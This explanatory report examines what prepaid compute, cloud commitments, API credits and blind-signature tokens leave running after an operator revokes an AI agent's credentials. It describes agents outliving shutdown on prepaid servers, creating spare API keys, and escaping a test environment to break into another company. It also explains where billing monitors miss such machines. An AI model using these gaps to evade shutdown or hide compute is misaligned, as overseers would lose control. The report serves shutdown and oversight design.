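# Prepaid compute, gift cards and GPU marketplaces: what can still be cancelled after purchase

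## What it means to cancel something already paid for

Prepaid computing is computing power that a customer pays for before using it. Examples include a server rented by the month, a long cloud contract, a balance of credits for an AI model, a gift card, and a deposit with a marketplace that rents out GPUs (the chips that do most AI work). To cut off a user, a company or an AI agent, people usually start by revoking its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open its accounts. That may not stop prepaid computing, because a resource can keep working after its buyer has lost every key.

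Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, runs on a rented server that is paid for through the 30th. On the 10th, its operator decides to shut it down and revokes its keys to the AI model, the company email and the hosting account. No payment is due before the 30th, so none can fail, and the server stays on. Any program the agent started there keeps running as long as it doesn't need anything the revoked keys gave access to. That may include the agent itself if the language model is also on the server.

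Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), treats disabling a leaked key and deleting unauthorized machines as separate steps. In its help page *What can I do if I notice unauthorized activity*, AWS tells customers who suspect an intruder to first replace and deactivate the exposed keys. Some steps later, they check every region for machines that nobody in the company launched and delete them. AWS's automatic response to leaked keys is similarly limited, because AWS wants to reduce the risk to the account "while avoiding disruption to your production workloads". That is a sensible default for a firm whose key has leaked, but it leaves the job of turning off the machines to whoever wants them off.

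Zhu and Wang (2026) construct a worse case in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. Before shutdown, an agent places a message in a queue and reserves something at an outside provider. The controller then sees that the cancellation has succeeded, the token (a digital key) is dead, and the local process has exited. But a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real effect. In their tests, such an effect went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that only retired the agent's authority centrally. It was rejected in the runs that added a barrier at the provider's end. The tests involved no live providers, so they show that the gap exists but not how often it causes problems in practice.

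Revoking a credential stops the actions that need it, but a machine with twenty days left on its rental can go on computing without one. The legal scholar Perez (2026) reasonably objects in *The Law of Stop* that a model's output does nothing until an ordinary program executes it, and that ordinary measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop that program. For the rented machine, the last two measures are needed too, and someone other than the operator usually has to take them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* similarly distinguishes revoking an agent's active session from permanently removing its identity and entitlements, but even permanent removal leaves the rental contract in place.

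This kind of off-boarding, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) models on an employee's departure, works only if someone knows what the agent has left behind. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes that a test environment log every task an agent starts, schedules or hands to another agent, so that a shutdown controller can cancel each one. But shutdown "can only stop activity still under the evaluator's control", which may well exclude a server in another company's data centre.

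### Three acts under one word

"Cancel" can mean three things. Stopping a service ends the work a machine does for a customer, whether or not any money comes back. Freezing a balance prevents anyone from spending the stored value but doesn't return it. Reversing a payment returns the money after the sale, for example through a refund or a chargeback, in which the buyer's bank takes a card payment back from the seller.

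Suppose the operator paid the hosting company $300 by card. Of this, $200 bought the server for the month and $100 remains in the account as credit.

- The hosting company switches the server off on the 10th and keeps the $200. It has stopped the service. The $100 is still there to spend, and no money has gone back.
- The hosting company instead locks the $100 while it looks into possible fraud. It has frozen the balance, and the server runs on to the 30th.
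- The operator disputes the charge and the bank returns the $300. That reverses the payment. The server and the credit stay as they were until someone at the hosting company connects the dispute with the account and acts on it.

Published terms also distinguish between these acts. Under its customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, AWS may suspend a customer's service. Suspension returns no money, and the customer still owes any fees AWS chooses to bill for that period. Sanctions law provides a clear example of freezing. When OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, requires a firm to block someone's property, nobody may transfer or withdraw it, but that person still owns it.

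The words for these acts are less distinct than the acts themselves. In NIST's *3.3 Terminate an Account* (2010), a working document from the US standards agency, a cloud provider may "freeze" a subscriber's account while the two sides sort out a problem. The freeze applies to the account, and the document does not specify what happens to any money in it. If the problem persists, the provider deals with the stored data, charges for that, closes the account and then revokes the subscriber's credentials. The operator in the opening case worked in reverse order, starting with the credentials.

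### Why a code gives a claim and no control

Most prepaid value, such as a credit balance, the money on a gift card or the remaining twenty days on a server, is an entry in a ledger that a company keeps. For cards and credits, that company is the issuer, which records the value and honours it. A bearer asset, such as a banknote, has no register of owners and belongs in practice to whoever holds it.

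Where a gift card's value is held in the issuer's records, the code only identifies an entry there. A stranger who copies the code can often spend the value, but if the issuer voids the entry, the code becomes worthless. A receipt gives its holder even less control. It is good evidence of a claim against the seller, perhaps one worth taking to court, but it does not prevent the seller from switching off a machine.

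Economists make a similar distinction between account-based money, where the system checks who is paying, and token-based money, where it checks that the thing offered is genuine. The New York Fed's *Token or Account Based* (2020) gives bank deposits as an example of account-based money and cash as an example of token-based money, then argues that the categories overlap. Bitcoin fits both because its users prove their right to spend with a private key, much as an account holder would, while the network checks the coin's history to make sure nobody has already spent it. The article also groups stored-value cards with cash, which would mislead anyone trying to cancel a card whose balance is stored on the issuer's server. For cancellation, it is more useful to ask who can change the record and whether spending needs that party's cooperation.

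Whether anyone can freeze the money matters most on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common, using cryptography to link the entries so that no single keeper can quietly rewrite them. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it. A stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a fixed sum of money, may be on the same kind of ledger and still have an issuer that can freeze it. Under the U.S. Congress's *GENIUS Act* (2025), which regulates stablecoins, a lawful order can require an issuer to seize, freeze or destroy tokens it has issued, or to prevent their transfer. Knowing that somebody paid "in crypto" is therefore not enough to tell whether anyone can freeze the money.

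In escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's money and pays it out as the seller delivers the service. Money still in escrow has not reached the seller, so it may be returnable. Whether anyone can retrieve it depends on who holds it or on the program's rules.

### Who may hold a switch

Seven kinds of party turn up again and again. Their usual reach looks roughly like this:

| Party | What it controls | What it can usually do |
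|---|---|---|
| Provider (a cloud or AI company) | Its own service and customer accounts | Stop the service; often freeze credit |
| Issuer | The record of a card's or credit's value | Freeze or void the balance |
| Marketplace operator | The matching of renters with machines, and renters' credit | Freeze credit; sometimes stop the service |
| Host | The physical machine | Stop the service |
| Payment company | The transfer of money | Reverse a payment or refuse the next one |
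| Regulator | Rules and orders within its remit | Require one of the others to act |
| Court | Orders in the case before it | Require one of the others to act |

When one firm fills several of these roles, it matters which one it is acting in. AWS also runs a marketplace where other companies sell software. Under its seller terms, AWS may disable a seller for any reason or none, on 30 days' written notice. The seller must then keep serving existing subscribers for at least 90 days, on terms no worse than before, unless it has stopped offering such products. AWS can end a subscriber's use sooner, but this takes a separate decision, because removing a seller does not itself cancel what the seller has already sold.

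Regulators and courts mostly act indirectly. In a 2026 paper on payment systems, the Federal Reserve notes that a bank controls its own internal records, and that regulators do not enforce their rules by operating those records directly. An order to freeze an account takes effect when somebody at the bank carries it out.

What it means to cancel a resource depends on who can stop it, on what grounds, how quickly, and who bears the loss. The answers can differ even within one document, such as the AWS customer agreement. AWS can suspend all or part of a service immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose AWS to liability. It can also do so for material breach, non-payment or insolvency. AWS must give at least 30 days' notice to end the agreement without a reason, but it can end the agreement immediately upon notice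 to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", a broader term than orders. The customer remains liable for fees already incurred.

These clauses permit AWS to suspend service but do not require it to, so an outsider who wants a machine turned off still has to persuade AWS that one of the grounds applies. "Immediately" applies only once AWS has decided to suspend. Until then, a prepaid machine can keep running for as long as its paid period or balance lasts.

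### Legal power, technical power and knowledge

A party may have the right to stop something but not the means, or have both but not know what to stop. Perez sees this mismatch as central to the problem with AI agents, because the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the system. To see what was missing in practice, Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Among cases where a stop had been possible, those involving informational or economic harm mostly lacked someone with clear legal authority, while those involving physical harm or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity. Machine coding of news-driven reports is imprecise, and few of these cases may have involved prepaid resources. Still,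 the difference gives reason to doubt that a better contract or a better off-switch would be enough alone.

Lawmakers can require issuers to have the technical means to freeze funds, as well as grant the legal power to order it. The GENIUS Act bars crypto service providers from offering a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the United States unless the issuer has the technological capability to comply with lawful orders, and will comply. When the Act was still a bill, the Senate Banking Committee described this duty as keeping "the technical ability to freeze and burn wallets". An order must also identify the stablecoins or accounts "with reasonable particularity", so somebody has to work out which ones hold an agent's money before the issuer can freeze it.

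For computing power, knowledge is often the scarcest of the three. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rated cutting off a particular account as highly feasible, and cloud companies do it widely. It judged that acting against a particular AI model was not possible without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider given an account number can act on it, but a provider asked to switch off the machine a certain agent is using may be unable to tell which machine that is. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a seller verifies who a customer is before or during a sale, helps to connect an account with a real person or company but does not reveal what the customer's machines are running.

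Perez recounts two episodes from the summer of 2026 in which not knowing who was using AI models affected how that use could be stopped. In June the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, which cut off more people than the order required. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion but did not know where it came from, so it could not tell the agents' owner to shut them down. OpenAI took another four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents.

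Anyone who receives a request to stop something also needs to know who is asking. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. A hosting company that switches off servers for anyone with a convincing email has the same weakness, which harms its paying customers.

Until the hosting company replies, the operator who revoked the keys on the 10th cannot confirm that the shutdown is finished. Zhu and Wang would allow three verdicts on a shutdown: finished, not finished, and indeterminate. Missing evidence counts as indeterminate, no matter how long it has been missing. By that standard, the operator can record the keys as revoked but must record the server's status as unknown.

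## Prepaid commitments at large cloud companies

A prepaid commitment is a contract to pay for a fixed amount or period of cloud use, in advance or in instalments. Large cloud companies sell commitments that last one or three years, compared with the twenty days left on the rented server in the opening example, and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Many of these contracts only fix a price and don't reserve a machine, so cancelling one, where the terms allow it, would not switch anything off.

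### What the customer buys

AWS (2026) defines a Savings Plan as a commitment to a consistent amount of usage per hour, for one or three years, in return for a lower price. A customer who commits to $10 an hour owes $10 for every hour of the term, even if no machine is running. AWS applies the discount automatically to eligible machines but doesn't reserve any for the customer. The customer can pay everything at the start, which AWS says is cheapest, pay at least half at the start and the rest monthly, or spread the whole sum over the term.

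A Reserved Instance is also mainly a discount, despite its name. An instance is a virtual machine, a share of a physical computer that works like a separate computer. The customer commits to a particular type of instance for one or three years. AWS holds capacity for the customer only if the commitment is for a single availability zone (a small cluster of data centres) rather than a whole region. In both cases, the discount applies to whichever matching instance is running.

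A prepaid commitment can hide a machine from the people who pay for it. Suppose a company has committed to $10 an hour and uses only $8 of it. If an AI agent starts a server that costs $1.50 an hour at the discounted price, the commitment covers the server and the company's computing charge stays the same. Someone watching for unexpected charges could easily miss the server, but a list of running machines or a report on how much of the commitment is being used would show it.

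AWS Capacity Blocks let a customer reserve GPU instances for particular dates, starting up to eight weeks ahead, in blocks of up to 64 (*Capacity Blocks for ML*). AWS recommends them for work that needs GPUs for days or weeks at a time, and charges the full price up front. On a block's last day, AWS begins shutting down any remaining instances at 11:00 UTC, and the block ends at 11:30. A workload in a Capacity Block will therefore stop by a known time unless somebody extends the block or moves the work to another machine.

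### Turning off a machine inside a commitment

None of these contracts prevents the customer from shutting down its own machines. A company that finds a rogue program on the third day of a two-week Capacity Block can terminate the instances that day. It won't get its money back, and anyone in the account with permission can start new instances in the block for the remaining eleven days. The company should therefore remove that permission too.

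Cancelling a prepaid commitment may refund the customer without stopping the service. According to AWS's *Returning a purchased Savings Plan*, a customer can return a plan of $100 an hour or less within seven days of buying it, if the calendar month hasn't ended and the customer has returns left. AWS then refunds any upfront payment in full. But the usage the plan covered continues, and AWS charges for it at the ordinary rate or applies another plan to it.

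The shutdown itself can go wrong in less obvious ways, several of which appear in AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges*:

- Elastic Beanstalk, a service that keeps web applications running, automatically relaunches instances that a customer stops. The customer has to terminate the Beanstalk environment first.
- If a customer disables a region that still contains machines or storage, these go on costing money and the customer can no longer reach them. The customer has to enable the region again to delete them.
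- Closing the account doesn't end the bills for Reserved Instances or Savings Plans, which continue until the term is over. Subscriptions to other companies' software through AWS's marketplace don't end automatically either.

AWS wrote this page to help customers avoid surprise bills, but it is also a good checklist for making sure a machine is off.

### Who may end an AWS commitment

Customers have very few ways to get out of a prepaid commitment. Under section 5.4.2 of the AWS (2026) Service Terms, last updated on May 11, customers cannot cancel Savings Plans or Reserved Instances, and they owe the charges for the whole term even after ending their agreement with AWS. Under section 5.5, they also cannot cancel or modify a Capacity Block. Later in May, AWS added similar explicit wording for reserved cache nodes and reserved database capacity, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that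 tracks changes to companies' terms.

Apart from the seven-day return, a customer can sell some Reserved Instances to another AWS customer through AWS's marketplace. More than a month of the term must remain, and AWS must have received the upfront payment. The buyer gets the discount, and the seller's machines keep running at the ordinary price. If AWS passes on an increase in the licence fee for Windows or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, customers can also end a Reserved Instance for that software and receive a proportionate refund. Customers cannot transfer Savings Plans or Capacity Blocks.

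AWS has much more freedom. For example, it can suspend a customer immediately upon notice. The customer agreement's notice clause lets AWS give that notice by email, and the notice takes effect when AWS sends it, whether or not anyone receives it. An agent or intruder who controls the account's mailbox therefore can't delay a suspension by ignoring the email. Customers must give AWS formal notice by fax, courier, registered or certified mail, or personal delivery, and a fax takes effect only after one business day.

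AWS can also end the whole agreement on 30 days' notice. It can end it immediately if the law or a government request requires it, or if its relationship with a technology supplier has ended or changed. If it has already suspended the customer, it can also terminate immediately when the problem can't be fixed or hasn't been fixed for 30 days.

Individual machines are even less protected. Section 5.8 of the Service Terms lets AWS terminate or replace a customer's computing resources because of "failure, retirement or other AWS requirements". The customer also gives up any right to physical access to the servers, so paying three years in advance does not give them possession of any hardware.

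The rule that a Capacity Block "cannot be canceled" probably doesn't stop AWS from suspending a customer who has bought one. Suspension takes away the use of the machines but leaves the purchase in place, so the rule and the suspension clause in the customer agreement can both apply. The suspension clause also covers "any portion or all of the Services", with no exception for reservations. A customer could argue that AWS must let the block run, because the rule doesn't say which party cannot cancel and is in the Service Terms, which prevail over the customer agreement where the two conflict. An arbitrator might read the contract differently than we do here.

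Ordinary termination would often come too late, because a two-week block that has already started will end before a 30-day notice period does. If the customer won't shut the workload down, AWS needs grounds for suspension or immediate termination.

### What happens to the money

AWS may waive the charges a customer would otherwise owe for a period of suspension, unless it later reinstates the account. That helps a customer who pays monthly more than one who has already paid. If a company paid $360,000 up front for three years, each month of suspension uses up $10,000 of that payment, and section 5.4.2 does not extend the term to make up for it.

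Termination can have a far larger effect. Amounts paid for Savings Plans and Reserved Instances are nonrefundable, but AWS gives back a proportionate share of the upfront fee if it ends the agreement "other than for cause". It does the same if it closes the pricing programme or withdraws that type of Reserved Instance. Suppose the agreement ends after exactly one year, when two years' worth of the $360,000, or $240,000, is still unused:

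| How the agreement ends | Refund |
|---|---|
| The customer ends it and closes the account | Nothing |
| AWS ends it without cause, on 30 days' notice | $240,000 |
| AWS ends it for cause, for example over an unremedied breach | Nothing |
| AWS ends it to comply with the law or a government request | $240,000 or nothing, depending on the reading |

The last row is uncertain because of how the contract is drafted. AWS's right to terminate to comply with government requests is under the heading "Termination for Cause", together with its right to terminate over an unremedied problem, but only the text of the second right includes the words "for cause". A customer who had done nothing wrong could argue that a government request is not a cause and claim the $240,000, while AWS could point to the heading. If the customer is under sanctions, the law may block the refund regardless of the contract.

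A customer might instead pay partly in instalments, with $180,000 upfront and $5,000 a month for three years, ignoring the slightly different discount. If AWS ended the agreement without cause after one year, it would refund $120,000. If the customer left then, it would lose that $120,000 and still owe another $120,000 in instalments.

AWS therefore has a financial reason to prefer termination for cause, and the customer has an equally strong reason to contest it. Anyone who asks AWS to cut off a tenant (the party that rents a machine and controls what runs on it) should expect this dispute. Good evidence of a breach helps AWS act quickly. AWS can also suspend service first, so that the machines are off while the two sides argue about the refund.

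Capacity Blocks have no such refund exception. Section 5.5 makes the full price nonrefundable and doesn't distinguish between a customer who changes its mind and one whose agreement AWS ends without cause. Under that wording, a company that had paid $50,000 for a block starting next month could lose the full amount if AWS ended its agreement without cause. AWS did write an exception for another product, the Spot Block, which is free if AWS takes the capacity back. The company might still get a refund through negotiation or under general law, but it couldn't rely on Section 5.5 for one.

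### Azure reservations

Microsoft Azure sells reservations and savings plans. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products and licensing, describes both as discounts in exchange for a commitment to use a service. As at AWS, giving up the discount does not turn off a virtual machine.

Microsoft lets customers cancel many reservations and get a refund for the remaining days, but the total cancelled commitment can't exceed $50,000 in any 12-month period for one billing profile or enrolment. In Microsoft's example, a customer with a three-year reservation at $3,000 a month, or $108,000 in all, can't cancel it until $58,000 of the commitment is spent. A customer with a single three-year reservation for $360,000 would still have $240,000 remaining after one year, and would have to wait 31 months until only $50,000 was left.

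Microsoft charges no fee for early cancellation but may introduce one of 12%, which would take $6,000 from a $50,000 refund. It bases refunds on the purchase price or the current price, whichever is lower, so a fall in prices reduces the refund. Microsoft returns card payments to the same card, but for some customers who pay by invoice it keeps the refund as credit towards a future reservation.

Only an owner of the reservation order can process a refund. If the sole owner was an employee whose account the company has closed, somebody has to assign a new owner first. Assigning the new owner before revoking the old owner's access is safer.

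Customers can also exchange a reservation for another of equal or greater value, and exchanges don't count towards the $50,000 limit. Under Microsoft's *Self-service exchanges and refunds for Azure Reservations*, customers won't be able to exchange reservations bought after February 1, 2027 if a savings plan supports the same service, though they can exchange older ones one final time. They can still trade a reservation in for a savings plan, but they then lose the limited right to a refund, because savings plan purchases are final according to Microsoft's *Azure saving plan cancellation policies*.

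Microsoft's right to suspend is somewhat narrower than AWS's, at least in its Online Subscription Agreement, last updated in March 2019. Under it, Microsoft suspends only the smallest necessary part of a service, and only for as long as the reason lasts. It gives notice first unless it reasonably believes it must act immediately, with at least 30 days' notice for non-payment. If the customer hasn't fully dealt with the problem within 60 days of the suspension, Microsoft may end the subscription and delete the data. In 2025, after EU sanctions, Microsoft cut off the Indian refiner Nayara Energy even though it had paid for its licences.

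### Google committed use discounts

Google's equivalent is the committed use discount. In a resource-based commitment, the customer agrees to pay for a minimum amount of processors, memory, GPUs or other hardware for at least one or three years. Google Cloud bills monthly, whether or not the customer uses the hardware. According to Google Cloud's *Committed use discounts (CUDs) for Compute Engine*, the customer can't cancel after purchase. Commitments to spend a certain amount can't be cancelled either, and Google Cloud won't move them to another billing account.

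A commitment alone doesn't reserve capacity. The customer needs a separate reservation, which holds machines in a particular zone even when they aren't running. But a customer who makes a resource-based commitment for GPUs must attach reservations for exactly the same type and number of GPUs. The customer can replace these reservations during the term, but can't delete or shrink them, so the GPUs stay available to the customer even after somebody shuts down the program that was using them.

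Two features of these commitments can complicate closing an account. If the customer has turned on automatic renewal, a commitment renews for another one or three years each time it ends, until somebody turns the setting off. Google also places a lien on any project (its unit for grouping a customer's machines and permissions) that has bought a commitment. The lien prevents people from deleting the project, so an operator may not be able to stop everything that way, but can still shut the machines down individually.

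If the same $360,000 were spread evenly over three years, a Google customer would have paid $120,000 after the first year. There would be no advance payment to refund, and the customer would still face $240,000 in bills. The customer may end the agreement for convenience, but the consultancy Redress Compliance (2026) notes in *Google's standard terms already grant you termination for convenience* that this right is "subject to any financial commitments", so the commitment remains after the agreement ends.

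Google has also been widening its powers to suspend and terminate customers. In October 2024, Google Cloud added a suspension clause headed "Generative AI Safety and Abuse", according to its change log. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that Google revised its terms in September 2026 so that it can suspend customers who pay in arrears if it reasonably sees a risk that they won't pay. Google can now also terminate immediately for a material breach that the customer can't cure, without first allowing 30 days to fix it. ConductAtlas also reports that Google may suspend services if a customer hasn't resolved a violation of its acceptable-use policy within 24 hours. That is a short deadline for a business that depends on the service, but an automated attack can do a lot of harm in a day.

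### Negotiated contracts and resellers

Large customers often negotiate their own agreements, which can change any of these rules. Most of these contracts are private, but a 2021 filing with the US securities regulator includes one with Google. The filing redacts the number of days the customer has to pay, but the obligation to pay remains non-cancellable.

Redress Compliance considers it almost impossible to get out of a Google spending commitment entirely. It advises customers to seek a partial exit worth 20 to 30 percent of the remaining commitment, which would be $48,000 to $72,000 if $240,000 remained. The firm sells advice on such contracts, so this range is best treated as a negotiator's estimate. It also suggests asking for wind-down periods, credit for unused commitments, and terms that reduce the commitment if certain events occur.

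A wind-down period protects a business from losing its systems overnight. If it also applies to suspension, it gives a harmful workload more time to run. A customer could ask for a long notice period in commercial disputes and still allow immediate suspension for security threats. Anyone trying to stop a large company's machines needs to know the contract that company signed, because the public terms show only the default.

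When a company buys Google's cloud through a reseller, both the reseller and Google can suspend the customer, so someone who wants a machine turned off can ask either one. The customer then has to work with the reseller to get the suspension lifted. At Microsoft, a customer who bought through a partner must ask the partner to cancel a reservation or obtain a refund.

### Compute forwards and futures

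Some buyers may soon fix the price of computing power through financial contracts instead of cloud commitments. Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*, reports that traders on the prediction market Kalshi could bet on whether the average cost of renting an Nvidia H200 chip in August would exceed $5 an hour. Each contract pays $1 or nothing, and Kalshi also uses these markets to produce price curves up to a year ahead. Because these contracts settle in cash, freezing one stops no workload, though it may deprive an agent of money to rent a machine. A deliverable contract is a claim on a host, and stopping the workload after delivery would again depend on someone who controls the machine. Akash, a blockchain-based GPU marketplace, has announced a product called Compute Forwards, and the effect of freezing one of these contracts will likewise depend on whether it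 settles in cash or computing power. In August 2026, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) asked for comments on compute derivatives, including physically settled swaps. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*, explain that the CFTC proposed no new rules but expects that such a market would need standards for any computing power that a seller must deliver.

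## Prepaid credits for AI models, with and without a named buyer

AI companies also sell prepaid access to their models, usually in much smaller amounts than cloud commitments. A developer buys credit and uses it to pay for requests that their software sends to a model through the company's programming interface (API). According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, new API accounts pay this way. The company can easily cancel this credit because it is a number in the customer's account. Cryptographers have also designed credits that the issuer cannot link to their buyer, which makes it much harder to cancel a particular buyer's credits.

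### Credit in a customer's account

OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) and Google's *Supplemental Paid Credit Terms*, last updated in March 2026, differ mostly in detail:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Normally one year | One year | 12 months, or when the agreement ends if that is earlier |
| Transfer or resale | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
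| Refund | Only where the law requires it | None | If the customer moves to paying in arrears, or where the law requires it |
| End of the account | OpenAI may terminate the balance | Credit expires if the customer closes the account | Customer loses the balance |

None of these terms provides for a refund on suspension or pauses the credit's expiry. If a company buys $1,200 of credit in January and loses access from March until the following January, the unspent part expires before access returns. OpenAI's terms also state that credit gives the customer no personal property right. A customer who wants the money back would probably have to rely on consumer law or show that the provider had no right to suspend the account.

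Anthropic can suspend service on broad grounds. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a clause in its commercial terms that covers breaches of its usage rules, services that the law prohibits, and a supplier cutting off Anthropic. The clause also excludes liability for the customer's losses. OpenAI can suspend the credit balance itself, which freezes it, or terminate it.

### Where the company checks a request

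Each request includes an API key. The company's server uses the key to find the account, and refuses the request if the key is invalid or the account has no credit. OpenAI's *Error codes* lists a 401 error for a revoked key and a 429 error, labelled "credit_balance_exhausted", for an empty balance. Anthropic's *Errors* lists a 401 for problems with the key and a 402 for problems with billing. The program may keep retrying on the customer's machine, but it gets no more answers from the model.

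Like a gift card code, the key only points to an entry in the company's records, so its holder can't take the credit elsewhere, and the credit is lost when the account closes.

Revoking one key leaves the balance available to every other key, so if an AI agent has made itself a second key, the operator has to find and revoke that one too. By contrast, according to Google's *Billing*, when the balance reaches $0, every key in every project on that billing account stops working, including keys used by programs that have nothing to do with the agent.

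Waiting for the balance to run out is unreliable, though, because many customers turn on automatic reloading, which charges their card whenever the balance gets low. Anthropic's terms allow this to continue until the customer opts out. An operator who wants an agent to run out of credit would first need to turn off reloading.

The cut-off may also come a little late. Google warns that customers can briefly overspend, and that it deducts the resulting negative balance from their next purchase. Customers can set a monthly spending cap for each project, but the billing data behind the cap can lag by about ten minutes, so an agent that spends $60 an hour could exceed its cap by about $10. Google warns that batch jobs and agent sessions may also exceed the cap. OpenAI lets a program keep one connection open for many requests, for up to 60 minutes. Even if a connection stayed open after its key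 stopped working, the program would need a valid key to open the next one.

Google automatically refunds unused prepaid credit when a customer who qualifies switches to paying monthly in arrears. The customer's programs can keep sending requests, which are then charged to the monthly bill. Closing the billing account stops the requests, but the customer loses the unused credit.

### How a blind signature works

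A company that sells credit this way can see which customer sent each request. Chaum (1983), in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, proposed electronic money that would prevent such tracking. A blind signature lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it. The usual analogy is a slip of paper in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer signs the outside, the signature goes through to the slip, and the buyer later takes the slip out.

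The common version uses RSA, a widely used signature system. The issuer picks two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n and another number e. It keeps a secret number d, chosen so that e·d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 3 and q = 11, then n = 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. The values e = 3 and d = 7 work because 3·7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Below, "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n.

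1. The buyer chooses a secret serial number m and a random number r that shares no factor with n, then hides the serial number by computing b = m·rᵉ mod n. If m = 5 and r = 2, this is 5·8 = 40, so b = 7.
2. The buyer pays and sends b. The issuer signs it by computing t = bᵈ mod n. Here 7⁷ = 823,543, so t = 28.
3. Because e and d cancel each other out, t equals mᵈ·r mod n. The buyer divides by r to uncover the signature, s = mᵈ mod n. Here s = 28/2 = 14.
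4. To spend the credit, the buyer sends m and s. The issuer checks that sᵉ mod n equals m. Here 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, as it should. If 5 isn't on the list of spent serial numbers, the issuer adds it and provides the service. Anyone who tries to spend the same credit again will fail.

The issuer sees the numbers 7 and 28 at the sale, perhaps next to the buyer's name and card number, and the numbers 5 and 14 at redemption. The two pairs match if r was 2. But a credit with serial number 31 and signature 4 matches the same sale if r was 7, because 31·7³ mod 33 is also 7. Every valid credit matches every sale for some value of r, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal which credit came from which sale.

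The small example is insecure because anyone can factor 33. A forger could also choose the signature 4, compute 4³ mod 33 = 31, and have a valid pair without paying. Chaum's scheme prevents this second attack by accepting only numbers with a recognisable pattern, which a forger is very unlikely to hit by chance. The issuer can't read what it signs, so it can't check an amount, and credits worth $1 and $10 need different keys.

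### What the issuer can still cancel

Suppose a company buys 1,000 one-dollar credits under its own name, spends 600, and then starts using the rest for an attack. The issuer can close the company's account and refuse to sell it more, but it can't cancel the remaining 400 credits because it never learned their serial numbers. It can calculate how many credits are outstanding by subtracting those spent from those sold, but it doesn't know who holds them.

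The issuer can still refuse a plainly harmful request at redemption, but it can't tell whether the next one comes from the same person. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that protects websites from attacks, describes the same problem in *Anonymous credentials* (2025). A website can block an offending request, but the user can carry on with the remaining tokens.

If a company discovers that an intruder has copied its credits, and it still has the serial numbers, it can send them to the issuer, which can mark the credits as spent. An operator shutting down its own agent could do the same with any credits it finds in the agent's storage. Cancelling credits this way depends on the buyer's records, whereas cancelling ordinary API credit depends on the issuer's.

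### Retiring a signing key

If the buyer won't cooperate, the issuer can stop accepting credits signed with a particular key. Privacy Pass, a family of internet standards built partly on blind signatures, supports this. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, by Celi, Davidson and colleagues, specifies that every token (a single-use proof, which would be a credit in a payment system) includes an identifier for the key used to issue it. The issuer publishes a list of its keys and can schedule new ones in advance. Celi and colleagues recommend replacing keys regularly to limit the harm if somebody steals one.

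Replacing keys regularly also gives credits an expiry date. If an issuer uses a new key each month and accepts the old one for another month, no credit lasts more than about two months. In an emergency, the issuer can make credits expire sooner by rejecting the old key, which takes effect once every server that checks credits stops accepting it.

Everyone else with credits under that key loses them too. Suppose 2,000 other customers bought credits in the same month and each has $100 left on average. To cancel the attacker's $400, the issuer has to void $200,000 of other people's credit. It can't simply refund these customers, because it doesn't know how much each has spent.

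An issuer could reduce the loss by letting customers log in and exchange unspent credits for new ones, up to the number they had bought. The new credits would again be untraceable, and the old ones would reveal little because nobody had spent them. The issuer could refuse the attacker's exchange. But *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) warns that people can pool their tokens because nothing ties a token to its holder. An accomplice who had already spent their own credits could exchange the attacker's 400 instead.

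Smaller batches would reduce the harm to other customers. If only 20 others shared the attacker's key, the issuer would void about $2,000 of other customers' credit instead of $200,000, but it would also know that each request under that key came from one of 21 customers. With one key per customer, it could cancel one customer's credits without affecting anyone else's, but it could also recognise all of that customer's requests, which would defeat the purpose of the blind signature. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that users' software check that the issuer is giving everyone the same keys.

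A key can also lose its value through no fault of any customer. In Privacy Pass, a separate party called the attester may check each user before the issuer signs a token, for example by setting a puzzle that is hard for bots. If attackers get past one attester's checks, websites may have to distrust all of the issuer's tokens, because they can't tell which attester approved each one.

### What people use today

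Privacy Pass is already widely used, mainly to show that a visitor has passed some check. According to Mozilla's *PACT*, Apple has used it in its devices since 2022 and gives each user a limited batch of single-use tokens at a time. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), sysdesign-wiki's summary of a Cloudflare post, reports billions of tokens per day on Cloudflare's network.

An issuer of such tokens can tolerate weak cancellation. If a user gets 100 tokens an hour, an attacker who loses access to new ones has at most 100 requests left from the latest batch, plus any tokens saved earlier. Prepaid AI credit would be riskier because customers buy more of it at once and expect it to last. Chainbound's *Private API Credits* proposes combining blind signatures and Privacy Pass for prepaid AI credit, but the standard terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tie credit to an account.

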